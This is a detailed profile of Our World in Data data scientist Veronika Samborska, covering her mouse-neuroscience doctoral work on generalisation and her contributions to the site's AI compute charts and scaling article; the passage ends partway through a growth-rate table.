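# Veronika Samborska: career, research and AI data work at Our World in Data

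## Career and role at Our World in Data

Veronika Samborska is a data scientist who worked from 2023 to 2026 at Our World in Data, a free online publication that gathers research and statistics on large global problems and explains them in charts and articles. Before joining, she earned a doctorate from the University of Oxford in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models to study how the brain processes information, and worked on the data journalism team of the Financial Times. Readers who follow artificial intelligence (AI) are most likely to know her name from Our World in Data's AI page or from a January 2025 article about why AI systems had become more capable, though most of the subjects she worked on at Our World in Data were unrelated to AI.

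### The publication and its publisher

Max Roser started Our World in Data in 2011. In a history he wrote for the site, he recalls paying for it by guiding bicycle tours around Europe and working on it alone for many years. Oxford's economics department hired him as a postdoctoral researcher in 2013, when the site was still a side project. By October 2025 it had around 100 million users a year, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Understanding our world, one dataset at a time* (2025).

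Our World in Data now covers more than 120 topics with over 14,000 interactive charts. It publishes long articles, short "data insights" that each explain one chart, and topic pages that gather the charts and writing on one subject. Most of the data comes from outside bodies such as the World Health Organization, the United Nations and the World Bank. The staff mainly find, clean and explain this data.

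Two institutions produce the site. Global Change Data Lab, a charity registered in England and Wales, owns and publishes it and maintains the data tools. Researchers in the Oxford Martin Programme on Global Development, at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School, supply the scientific content. The two institutions are less separate in practice than they are formally, because Roser directs the Oxford programme, runs the charity with the economist Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, and edits the publication.

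Reader donations and foundations, including the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving, fund Our World in Data (*How we're funded*, 2024). Asked about donors' influence in an online question-and-answer session in June 2023, Edouard Mathieu, who heads data and research, replied that the staff plan and decide everything they publish and that funders never review it (Mathieu, *AMA*, 2023). Some grants come with conditions, which he described as broad, such as improving the content on democracy. This is the organisation's own account, but it specifically addresses the suspicion that a funder might have ordered a particular article.

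### Data scientists, researchers and writers

Mathieu joined in 2020, led the work on COVID-19 for the first couple of years, and became Head of Data and Research in 2023. He manages the researchers, writers and data scientists, so Samborska worked in his team.

In a 2024 notice for a junior data scientist, Our World in Data described a job that involves collecting, transforming and documenting data and getting it to readers. Mathieu wrote that his team spent "heaps of time" importing data that was hard to access, poorly documented or wrong in places. In an *FAQ* for people hoping to join the data team, he says that 90% of the effort goes into ordinary maps and line charts with exactly the right titles, footnotes and annotations. He values the ability to write clear text for these charts at least as highly as experience with visualization. He also thinks that people with a solid understanding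 of academic research tend to do well in the job, which helps to explain why Samborska, a neuroscientist, would fit. Her colleagues on the data side included an astrophysicist and an ecologist.

Researchers and writers are more involved in developing the argument. Our World in Data's advertised role leading its economics work involved running projects that explain the data on poverty, inequality and growth, in close collaboration with the data scientists. In *We're looking for a writer*, deputy editor Hannah Ritchie (2026) asked for a senior writer who already publishes single-authored pieces and builds arguments from data and research. Bylines occasionally state how the work was divided. *How much development aid is spent on climate change?* (Ritchie and Arriagada, 2026) credits Ritchie with "writing" and the data scientist Pablo Arriagada with "data".

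The division is loose, though. In the winter of 2024–25, Our World in Data published two articles on migration by Simon van Teutem, a writer, and Tuna Acisu, a data scientist. Samborska also wrote articles. The team is also small. In January 2026, the staff page listed ten people in the data and research group, not counting Mathieu and Ritchie, for all 120 topics.

### From Oxford to Our World in Data

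The documented part of Samborska's career starts with her doctorate. In her thesis, *Frameworks for generalisation of flexible behaviour* (2023), she studied how animals draw on earlier experience when they face a new problem. The year comes from a library catalogue and may not be the year she finished the research.

Veronika Samborska joined Our World in Data in 2023, according to her author page there, which also mentions a recently finished doctorate and earlier work at the Financial Times. The page doesn't give the month, but she had started by 21 September 2023, when Our World in Data announced an update of its AI topic page and credited her as one of the authors.

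It is unclear whether Samborska worked at the Financial Times before her doctorate, during it, or between finishing it and joining Our World in Data. "Previously" in her profile means only that the job came before Our World in Data. Neither this profile nor the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Veronika Samborska* gives dates for the job, a title, or the name of a single story. Financial Times articles under her byline are not easy to find, but a person who prepares data or graphics for other reporters need not share their byline. The two organisations do similar kinds of work. Asked in June 2023 which neighbouring kinds of work the world could use more of, Mathieu suggested news reporting in the style of Our World in Data, and named the data teams of the Financial Times and The Economist among those that came somewhat close to it.

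Neither profile includes her schooling or first degree. The omission does not indicate anything about her education, because staff profiles at Our World in Data vary a good deal in which qualifications they list. Mathieu's includes his master's degree from Sciences Po in Paris, while Ritchie's starts with her doctorate.

The Oxford Martin School lists Samborska as "Data Scientist at Our World in Data" in its Programme on Global Development. That profile was still online in April 2026 but is now out of date. By 26 November 2026, Our World in Data had moved her to its list of former team members, with the title "Data Scientist" and the years 2023–2026. The entry does not give a month, a reason for leaving or a next employer, and no later post is on record.

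Our World in Data evidently updates its staff pages late, so older versions are little help in establishing the month Samborska left. In January 2026 she was still listed in the data and research group, but the same page listed van Teutem as a current colleague, and the November list dates his departure to 2025. Her author page still had its old text in June 2026, including the "recently finished" doctorate, which was by then about three years old. A present-tense profile from the first half of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that she was still in the job.

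### Subjects and colleagues

Samborska's profile gives her training and previous employer but does not name a field, so what she worked on has to be inferred from the eleven topic pages and data tools under her name on the author page. Several of her colleagues had a declared field. For example, Bastian Herre worked on democracy, human rights and armed conflict, and Our World in Data hired Arriagada to expand its work on poverty and inequality.

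Three of them cover the climate: one on global temperatures, sea level and ice, one on monthly temperature anomalies in each country, and one on wildfires. The others cover plastic pollution, oil spills, urbanization, cardiovascular disease, education, terrorism, tourism and AI.

She seems to have covered this wide a range of topics from the start. Within six weeks in the autumn of 2023, Our World in Data published the updated AI page, a major overhaul of its work on education and a page on plastics, all with her as a co-author. Mathieu explained that the team chooses topics by how large the problem is, whether good data exists, and how well others already cover it, so the list is not a reliable guide to her personal interests. She may have worked on terrorism and then on tourism to fill gaps in the site.

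The plastics page is a fair example of how Samborska worked with others. It covers how much plastic ends up in the ocean and where it comes from, and its byline lists Ritchie, Samborska and Roser, in that order. Ritchie has a doctorate in geosciences and specialises in the environment. She has been at Our World in Data since 2017 and was its head of research before she became deputy editor. Roser is credited on a large share of the topic pages, across subjects. Judging by their job descriptions, Samborska handled the data and charts while Ritchie did most of the writing, but this is a guess because the byline doesn't list their roles.

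Her co-authors on the AI page were Roser, Mathieu and Charlie Giattino. Giattino, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from Duke University, joined in 2020 as a researcher, moved to operations and later led the communications work. According to an older, undated Our World in Data staff list, he had previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and at AI Impacts, a nonprofit. He appears to have the most direct background in AI research organisations of the four. He too left in 2026, and only Roser and Mathieu remain on staff from the group behind the 2023 update.

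### What a credit shows

A person's contribution to Our World in Data can appear as sole authorship of an article, shared authorship of a topic page, an acknowledgement, or an entry in the code's change history. These records support very different conclusions about what Samborska did or thinks, so they have to be considered separately.

Samborska is the sole author of the 20 January 2025 article about how larger inputs made AI more capable. Sole authorship is the best evidence of a person's views, because one author makes the argument and answers for it, even if an editor has gone over the text. However, Mathieu wrote in 2023 that Our World in Data had no plans to publish its own forecasts, because readers come to it for a synthesis of what is already known, so an author there may have firm opinions about the future of AI and never publish them.

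It is harder to tell who wrote what in an article with two authors. The piece on development aid by Ritchie and Arriagada opens in the first person singular, with a question the writer has had "for a while" and the causes she cares about. Only the labels in the byline show that these are Ritchie's concerns. In March 2025, Samborska and Ritchie shared a byline on an article about how global temperatures rise through the natural swings of El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a Pacific climate cycle. Our World in Data lists Samborska first and gives neither author a label, so outsiders can't tell who chose a given phrase, though both presumably stand behind the findings.

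Joint credit for a topic page is even weaker evidence. It shows that someone helped build or revise the page, but very little about what they did. The October 2023 education overhaul is credited to Ritchie, Samborska, Ortiz-Ospina, Roser and Natasha Ahuja, who was Roser's executive assistant at the time. These five are very unlikely to have made similar contributions. A byline can also omit people. Julia Broden, a data analyst, helped with the AI page in 2022, according to Our World in Data's staff list, but she is not one of the four people credited on the 2023 update. Quoting a sentence from such a page as Samborska's opinion would therefore be a guess.

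An acknowledgement is an author's note of thanks, typically for comments on a draft or help with the data. It is good evidence that the person thanked had contact with the work, but not that they agreed with it, since an author may also thank a colleague who objected to much of the article.

Of the four sources, code contributions give the most exact record of work, but they reveal almost nothing about opinions. Our World in Data makes its tools open source, according to the programme description on the Oxford Martin School's *Pablo Arriagada* page, so anyone can look up who changed the data pipeline and when. The pipeline is the code that downloads, cleans, documents and publishes the data behind the charts. It can show, for example, that someone updated a chart of AI test scores on a particular day, but that person may have no view on where AI is heading.

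Some chart pages also name the people who look after the data. For example, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* lists Arriagada and the data engineer Mojmír Vinkler under "Managed by", with the next update expected in July 2027. This label shows who is responsible now. Since Samborska has left, charts she built may well carry a colleague's name, and the dated code history is a better record of her work on them.

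## Doctoral research on how the brain reuses knowledge

Samborska's doctoral research examined how an animal applies what it learned in one problem to another with the same structure but a different layout. Neuroscientists call this generalisation. People do it constantly, as when they enter an unfamiliar restaurant and know to find a table, to expect the starter before the main course and to pay at the end. The brain has to pick out what related situations have in common and connect it to the particulars of the present one, such as where the tables are.

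*Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex for generalizing the structure of problems* (2022), published in *Nature Neuroscience*, compared the two brain regions in mice as the animals moved between such problems. Samborska's co-authors were James Butler, Mark Walton, Timothy Behrens and Thomas Akam, all at Oxford or University College London.

One region was the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and choosing actions. The other was the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory and navigation. The team recorded from a part of the hippocampus called dorsal CA1.

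Samborska and her co-authors based their hypothesis on earlier research on navigation. The rodent hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot. These cells change where they fire when the animal is in a different room, which neuroscientists call remapping. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, keep much the same firing pattern from room to room. The researchers thought the brain might represent tasks in a similar way, with a general outline in the cortex and a version specific to the current situation in the hippocampus.

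### A trial, a reversal and a new layout

The mice worked in a box with small ports in one wall. Each port could light up, detect a mouse's nose and release a drop of water, which the mice wanted because they had little to drink outside the experiment.

Every trial started when the initiation port lit up. Once the mouse had poked its nose in, two choice ports lit up and the mouse chose one. A quarter-second sound then signalled the result, with a pure tone if water was coming and white noise if not. One choice port gave water much more often than the other, with probabilities that started at 90% and 10% and narrowed to 80% and 20% during training. Even the better port sometimes gave no water, so a mouse did best by tracking the results of several trials.

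Once a mouse was choosing the better port about 75% of the time, the researchers swapped the two ports' reward probabilities, and the mouse had to learn this from the results. This is reversal learning, a standard test of how flexibly an animal or person gives up a choice that used to be rewarded. After ten reversals, the researchers moved the mouse to a new layout with the initiation and choice ports in different places. The rule stayed the same, but the mouse had to make different movements to follow it.

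Nine mice each completed ten layouts. Over successive layouts, they needed fewer trials to reach the 75% threshold and made fewer mistakes in the order of a trial, such as trying the second choice port when they should have gone back to the initiation port. In the early layouts they took many reversals to learn a new sequence of pokes, but by the end of training they learned it within one reversal.

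The mice could have done some of this just by following the lights. To check, the team lit only one choice port on a quarter of the trials. The mice were as likely to poke the port with the better odds as the one that was lit, so they were using what they had learned about rewards. Samborska and colleagues accept that the lights may have helped while a layout was new.

General practice is harder to rule out as an explanation. All ten layouts had the same structure, and no comparison group trained on problems with different structures, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the box. But as training went on, rewards from up to 11 trials back had a growing influence on the mice's choices. Learning how reversals work would cause that change, while familiarity with the equipment would not obviously do so.

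The article compares this kind of abstraction to two ideas from machine learning. In transfer learning, training on one task helps a system with another. In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", experience with many tasks makes a system faster at learning the next one. The team say their mice's faster reversals directly demonstrate meta-learning.

### How the neurons behaved

The researchers then implanted fine silicon probes and recorded 556 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of four mice and 345 in the hippocampus of three others. The remaining two mice yielded no data. The layout now changed within a session, after four reversals, so the team could follow the same neuron through three layouts. They chose the layouts to separate a port's place from its role. With arbitrary numbers for the ports, the design was:

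| Layout | Initiation port | Choice A | Choice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Port 1 | Port 2 | Port 3 |
| 2 | Port 4 | Port 2 | Port 5 |
| 3 | Port 1 | Port 2 | Port 4 |

Port 4 started the trial in layout 2 but was a choice port in layout 3. A neuron that fires at port 4 in both layouts is responding to the place, while one that fires at port 1 in layout 1 and at port 4 in layout 2 is responding to the role, because each port started the trial in that layout.

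Many prefrontal neurons responded to a port's role in the task. One fired at the initiation port in every layout, and another responded to reward at every choice port. Hippocampal neurons more often responded to a particular port, and some remapped, firing at a port in one layout but not at the same port in another. However, some hippocampal neurons responded to the same role across layouts, and some prefrontal neurons responded to particular ports.

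Analyses of all the neurons together showed the same difference. In one, the team trained a classifier to identify the part of the trial a mouse was in from its neural activity, then tested it on a different layout. When the classifier made errors on prefrontal activity, it mostly confused equivalent moments, such as choice A and choice B. With hippocampal activity, it tended to pick whatever had happened at the same physical port in the first layout.

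Port 2 was a useful control because its place and role never changed. Hippocampal activity there still differed between layouts, but prefrontal activity did not. The mice sometimes reached port 2 from a different starting point, so their movements could have caused the hippocampal difference, but it remained after the team removed the effects of nose position, speed and acceleration.

Another analysis separated the events that the activity reflected from the neurons that were active. For each layout, the team put the average activity in a matrix D, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment in four types of trial (choice A or B, with or without a reward). They split this matrix with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers:

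D = UΣVᵀ

Each column of U describes a group of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. Each row of Vᵀ is a time course over the trial, and Σ contains the weight of each pair of group and time course. The team then took U₁ and V₁ from one layout and measured how well they described the activity in another, D₂:

- D₂V₁ tests whether the same time courses appear, in whichever neurons.
- U₁ᵀD₂ tests whether the same neurons are active together, at whatever time.
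- U₁ᵀD₂V₁ tests both at once. Large values on its diagonal mean that the same groups of neurons did the same job in both layouts.

Recordings drift over time, so the researchers compared each result with how well patterns from one half of a layout described the other half.

In both regions, the time courses fitted a new layout as well as the old one. Time courses from one region also fitted the other, even though the two regions were recorded in different mice. The groups of neurons fitted a new layout less well, especially in the hippocampus. So both regions responded to the same events in every layout, but the prefrontal cortex reused more of the same neurons.

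Activity that reflected a longer history of rewards followed this pattern too. The team used each mouse's previous 12 trials to estimate how likely it was to choose A next, and the activity of neurons in both regions varied with this estimate. In prefrontal neurons, the activity varied in a similar way across layouts whichever port the mouse chose, but in hippocampal neurons this was true only when the mouse chose port 2, which never moved.

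Samborska and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex abstracts the structure that related problems share, and that the hippocampus maps this structure onto the current situation.

### How strong the evidence is

The 901 neurons came from only seven mice, all male. Neurons from the same animal are not independent evidence, so the team also ran a test that shuffled whole animals between the two groups, and the differences between the regions remained. But there are only 35 ways to divide seven mice into groups of four and three, so even the most extreme result has a 1 in 35 probability of arising by chance, or about 3%, which is not far below the usual 5% threshold.

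No mouse had probes in both the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. The two groups performed equally well, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results. But separate recordings can't show whether information passes from the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, so the conclusion about the hippocampus is the weaker of the two. Hippocampal activity depended on the layout, as expected if the hippocampus fits a general structure to each situation, but it could look much the same if the hippocampus stored every layout as a separate memory. The mice had stopped improving across layouts before the recordings began, so the data come from expert animals and do not show how the abstraction forms.

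The evidence is also correlational, because the team did not switch either region off. In a news report on the article, *Study explores how the brain allows the use of previous knowledge*, Fadelli (2022) wrote of the two regions' "crucial role", which recordings alone cannot establish.

Other researchers have since interfered with activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus in the flexible adaptation of goal-directed behavior* reports that inhibiting ventral CA1 in mice impaired reversal learning but not the learning of the original rule. Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, found that mice need the ventral hippocampus to infer which of two hidden situations they are in. Samborska's team recorded from the dorsal hippocampus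 instead. Renström, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Dependent Effects of "Too Little and Too Much" Medial Prefrontal Activity*, found that inhibiting the medial prefrontal cortex in rats impaired early reversals, though they describe the earlier evidence as mixed. These experiments make it more plausible that both regions matter for reversals, but they don't settle whether the prefrontal cortex carries a rule over to a new layout.

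Some of the same researchers, Walton, Akam and Behrens, complicated the prefrontal result in a later study with El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (2024). Mice did a harder set of tasks, collecting four rewards in a repeating loop, with the reward locations changing from task to task. In the medial frontal cortex, 74% of neurons responded to how far the mouse had got towards its next reward, and they kept doing so in new tasks. But a neuron that was most active after the second reward in one task might be most active after the fourth in another. About 24% of neurons kept the same step in the loop from task to task, close to the 25% expected by chance.

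El-Gaby and colleagues include the 2022 article among the studies that found signals resembling progress towards a goal. If they are right, many of the prefrontal neurons in Samborska's study may have reflected how close the mouse was to a possible reward rather than its position in an abstract outline of the task. The 2022 task could not easily separate the two, because each trial had a single goal. Progress towards a goal would not explain all the prefrontal activity, since some of it also reflected the history of rewards over many trials. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Neural maps of world and behaviour in frontal-entorhinal circuits* (2025), is partly based on the same experiments as the 2024 study. Harris also looked in the entorhinal cortex for a general code for position in the loop, and early recordings showed no sign of one.

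Researchers also disagree somewhat about the hippocampus. In *Experience‐Dependent Reorganization of Hippocampal CA3 Neuronal Ensembles Associates With Memory Generalization*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded from CA3, a part of the hippocampus next to CA1, while mice applied one rule to different arrangements of a maze. Between the first and second days of testing, the mice improved and the activity for the different arrangements became more alike. Samborska's mice had practised on many more layouts and their CA1 activity still differed between them, so the two parts of the hippocampus may work differently. *Neural mechanisms of cognitive generalization across species*, a review by Quan, Song and Qing, describes the hippocampus as helping to create abstract rules, a role that the 2022 article attributes mainly to the prefrontal cortex.

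### The conference paper and the thesis

Samborska had presented an earlier version of the experiment at a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience. *Generalisation of structural knowledge in hippocampal – prefrontal circuits* (Samborska, Akam and colleagues, 2019) reported the same main difference between the regions. The paper lists her address as Oxford's Nuffield Department of Clinical Neurosciences, so she was doing this research there by 2019.

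The conference paper links the work to navigation more directly. The team ran one of their analyses on another group's recordings of grid cells and place cells, made in two enclosures. The grid cells kept their relationships to one another, as the prefrontal neurons had, and the place cells remapped, as the hippocampal neurons had. The team called this "preliminary evidence" that the brain generalises in similar ways in spatial and non-spatial tasks.

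In the 2019 paper, the team reported 567 prefrontal neurons from four mice and 396 hippocampal neurons from another four. In the 2022 article, they reported 345 hippocampal neurons from three mice, without explaining the decrease in the main text.

Samborska is the first author of both papers, though she and Akam are marked as equal contributors on the 2019 paper. The first author in this field has usually done most of the hands-on work, so these papers are better evidence of her own work than her joint credits at Our World in Data.

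Samborska's thesis is titled *Frameworks for generalisation of flexible behaviour: insights from mouse behaviour and neural computation*. The library catalogue lists Behrens as the other contributor, probably because he supervised it. The abstract opens with much the same idea as the 2022 article, that few situations are truly new. Given the title and this opening, the mouse experiment probably makes up a large part of the thesis.

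## Building the AI charts

Our World in Data started its AI topic page before Samborska joined in 2023. The page, *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 2023 and lists Mathieu, Giattino, Samborska and Roser as its authors. But Roser wrote in his December 2022 article for the site, *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, that the team was already building "a repository of AI-related metrics" at the same address.

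Some of the page's wording is older too. Its introduction says that many AI experts see a real chance of human-level AI within decades, and that some expect it much sooner. Roser's 2022 article has almost the same sentence, so the introduction probably reflects his views more than Samborska's.

The best-known chart in the collection also predates her involvement. It plots the computation used to train AI systems since 1950, and the credit reproduced in *History of AI and Neural Networks*, a guide from the university library Phillips Library, lists only Giattino, Mathieu and Roser. In a 2022 article, Roser wrote that Giattino regularly updated the interactive version, and he thanked colleagues, including Julia Broden, for comments and help with the article's visualizations. Samborska therefore joined a project that others had designed and were already maintaining.

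### When Samborska started on AI data

The earliest sign of Samborska's involvement is her joint byline on the September 2023 update of the topic page. The credits under individual charts add little, because each chart's suggested citation treats it as part of the topic page and lists the page's four authors. By July 2024, for example, her name was under Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which Giattino had been updating before she arrived. The citation year is no more informative, since *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) uses figures from a Microsoft report on the first quarter of 2026.

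In March 2023 Roser published *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, an Our World in Data article about investment and research in AI. In an undated early copy on one of Our World in Data's test sites, he thanks Broden, Giattino, Mathieu and Joe Hasell for comments on the drafts and charts. After a revision in August 2024, he also thanks Samborska. The source for a chart of the share of US and Canadian computer science doctorates that specialised in AI had stopped updating the data, so the revision replaced that chart with one of the number of AI doctorates. Roser probably added Samborska's name because she helped with this change, though he doesn't say so.

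The team also added AI data in 2024. An entry for Our World in Data's *Training computation (petaFLOP)* (2024) is dated 15 February and covers 25 language models, using data from Epoch AI, the research organisation that supplies the site's figures on AI models. In July the team added Epoch AI data on the price and performance of computer chips. Neither entry includes the name of the person who prepared it.

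Her involvement began by September 2023, so a start date of about 2024 is too late. About 2024 is a reasonable date for her first contribution to a particular piece of AI work, but the main evidence for this is one line of thanks.

### Compute, parameters and tokens

Many of the AI charts show how large a model is or how much computation was used to train it. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that a computer repeatedly adjusts during training to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

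Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, and a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ of them. Roser's 2022 article gives 470 petaFLOP for AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and 2.5 billion petaFLOP for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. FLOP, which counts total operations, is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed.

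Language models process text in tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Four tokens are about three English words. The amount of training data for a language model is usually measured in tokens.

For most language models, a simple formula connects the three quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many, or four, for a total of six FLOP per parameter per token.

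### From Epoch AI's database to a chart

LongCat-2.0, a language model that the Chinese company Meituan released on 29 June 2026, is a good example of how a model reaches the charts. Epoch AI's database covers over 3,700 machine learning models, but the main charts include only those it considers notable. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a model qualifies if it meets at least one of these criteria:

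- It improved on the state of the art.
- Other researchers cited it heavily.
- It had more than a million monthly users.
- It was historically significant.
- It cost more than a million dollars to train.

LongCat-2.0 very likely met the last of these criteria, because training PaLM took about a quarter as much compute and, by an estimate Roser cites, cost $9–23 million. The criteria favour large and famous models, so the charts represent the typical AI model poorly.

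Epoch AI next needs a figure for training compute, and it uses the developer's if one has been published. Otherwise, it prefers to count the operations from the model's design and training data, as in the formula above. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of training data, or roughly 26 trillion words. The formula then gives 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the figure in the data is 1.008 × 10²⁵, about 33 times lower.

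The likely explanation is that LongCat-2.0, like many recent models, uses only a small part of its network for each token, so only the active parameters count towards N. With 48 billion active parameters, the formula gives exactly 1.008 × 10²⁵. This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, and Epoch AI may have reached its figure another way.

Epoch AI can also estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the training time. In its example, a laboratory discloses that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, for 45 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in AI training, so the theoretical maximum is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of full speed, the total would be 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 30% it would be 3.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI prefers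 counting operations because that doesn't require guessing this percentage. With less information, it may work from the training cost or compare the model's test scores with those of other models.

Each entry also gets a confidence label. Epoch AI intends the ranges as 90% confidence intervals, so they should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The last column applies each range to LongCat-2.0's figure as an illustration.

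| Label | Typical basis | Range | Range around 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Specific technical details from a reliable source | Within 3 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | A detailed leak, or a vague but trustworthy source | Within 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Comparison with models of similar ability | Within about 31 times | 3.3 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

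Epoch AI gives each model a single confidence label covering compute, parameters and training data, based on the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can therefore have a low confidence label because its training data figure is a guess.

These ranges matter much less for the long-run trend than for comparisons between individual models. PaLM used about five million times as much compute as AlexNet, so a tenfold error in either figure would still leave an enormous increase. But if two recent models differ by a factor of three and both estimates are "likely", readers can't tell from the chart which model used more compute.

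Our World in Data then runs the figures through its own pipeline. Its *data-diff* (2026), an automatically generated comparison of the AI data before and after a refresh on 30 August, shows that LongCat-2.0 was added. The pipeline divided the model's compute by 10¹⁵ to get 10.08 billion petaFLOP and converted its release date to 28,303 days since the start of 1949. It also recorded the model's field as "Language" and its developer as "Industry". None of the main table's eight columns was for Epoch AI's confidence label, so anyone who used the table alone would have seen a precise number without a range.

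Adding the model raised Our World in Data's count of large-scale AI systems from 526 to 527, and the number from China from 202 to 203. The update also added two other models, MiniMax-M3 and a version of Qwen3.8, but the count excluded both because they had no compute figures. This Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 50% more than LongCat-2.0. The count can therefore miss very large models whose developers disclose too little for a compute estimate.

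Existing entries change as well. In the same refresh, a DeepSeek model disappeared from the table, and another Qwen model moved from "Language" to "Multiple domains". A reader who downloads the data twice may get different results for past models even if the charts' design hasn't changed.

### Samborska's code changes in 2025

Our World in Data keeps its pipeline in a public repository, *etl*, which contains nearly 17,000 commits (saved sets of changes to the code, each with a date and an author).

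Exceeds AI, a service that automatically summarises programmers' work, has a profile of Samborska's commits from February to October 2025. The profile is useful mainly as an index to the commits, because its tone is promotional ("delivered business value") and software can misjudge what a change did or how much it mattered. But the subjects, including climate, education and tourism, fit what else is known of her work, and some of the changes can be compared with dated versions of the charts.

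AI appears in only two of the eight months in the profile, April and October. If the profile is roughly right, AI was a small part of her programming even in the year of her AI article.

The April entry concerns preparations for the 2025 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report of AI statistics. Samborska reportedly removed duplicates from the data on industrial robots, standardised the data on companies' use of AI, and added a category to the investment data. *Share of companies using artificial intelligence technology* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) charts the data on companies, which comes from a McKinsey survey. The timing is consistent with Our World in Data's chart *Global investment in generative AI* (2025), which was updated on 8 April to include figures up to 2024.

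The team adjusts the investment charts for inflation because a dollar bought more in 2019 than in 2024. Ideally, the adjustment would use the prices of the things AI companies buy, such as chips and researchers' time, but no such price index exists. The team chose the US Consumer Price Index, which tracks ordinary household spending, before Samborska's 2025 work, and Roser explained in his 2023 article that they had debated the choice at some length. The adjusted figures show how large the investments are compared with other uses of the money, but they are a poor measure of how much AI equipment the investments paid for.

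The evidence for October is more detailed. According to the profile, Samborska rewrote the descriptions for the data on chips, explaining what "performance per dollar" means and whether it includes running costs. In September, the description in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) only introduced graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for AI, and gave the unit. After an update dated 10 October, Our World in Data specified that prices were in 2024 dollars and that performance meant calculations with 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places.

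Because the chart is based on 32-bit calculations, it compares old and new chips fairly on one task, but it probably understates how much cheaper AI training has become. Newer chips can often calculate much faster with less precise numbers, and AI developers take advantage of this.

Samborska probably wrote at least some of these notes, since the dates and subject match, but she may not have written all of them. The processing notes for the 2024 and 2025 versions of the chip data both start with a passage on AI investments that is worded much like Roser's 2023 explanation, so someone evidently reused an older text. A colleague could also have updated the figures while she worked on the descriptions.

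### The charts in late 2026

By December 2026, readers could switch a single chart of notable models between compute, parameters and training data. The chart could also colour each model by whether the developer had reported the compute or Epoch AI had estimated it. It showed compute in FLOP, whereas Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* still used petaFLOP in April.

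Our World in Data counts a figure as reported if Epoch AI lists "Reported" among the methods used to obtain it, and as estimated otherwise, including for the few models with no recorded method. The estimated group therefore includes both careful counts of operations and guesses from test scores, and the charts show them in the same colour.

The chart's "last updated" date was 12 March 2025, but Our World in Data had retrieved the figures on 26 November 2026. The March date belongs to a version of the dataset that the team has kept refreshing. At least some of these updates seem to be automatic, because the August comparison came out shortly after seven on a Sunday morning, eleven days after the previous download. Samborska had also left by the November download, so her name under the chart is not evidence that she had any part in its latest figures or new design.

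Other AI datasets that she apparently worked on in 2025 have also been updated. The generative AI investment series now runs to 2025. Our World in Data warns that it underestimates total spending on AI because it leaves out publicly traded companies, including the large technology firms. The robot data runs to 2024. For most countries, the number of robots in use is estimated by assuming that each one works for exactly 12 years, although Our World in Data notes that the real average may be closer to 15. Since the month she left is unknown, either she or a colleague could have made these updates.

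## The 2025 article on scaling AI

Samborska's fullest public statement on AI is Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). According to its subtitle, the path to today's advanced systems has been "more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". Her argument has four steps:

1. Developers have enormously increased training data, parameters and training compute, and the three need to grow together.
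2. Larger systems tend to perform better, even without substantial changes to the algorithms.
3. A lot of the recent improvement in AI has therefore come simply from scale.
4. Some abilities appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. Harmful behaviour could appear in the same way, so it is important to track the inputs.

The main text is more cautious than the subtitle. Samborska writes that scientific advances "have played a role" and that scaling has worked "so far".

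### Growth since 2010

The oldest entry in the Epoch AI data Samborska uses is Theseus, Claude Shannon's 1950 robotic mouse, which learned its way through a maze. It has 40 data points, one for each wall, and 40 parameters. When she wrote the article, the largest model on record had 1.6 trillion parameters. The record for training compute was 50 billion petaFLOP, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a computation that would take a single high-end graphics card about 45,000 years.

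Compute doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and much faster after that. The table gives her growth rates as yearly factors. Most of these rates cover 2010 to October 2024. The last column has later figures, mostly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Quantity | Samborska's figure | Growth per year | Later Epoch AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, all models | Doubles every 9–10 months | 2.3–2.5 times | – |
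| Training data, language models | Triples every year | 3 times | 3.7 times |
| Parameters | Double every year | 2 times | – |
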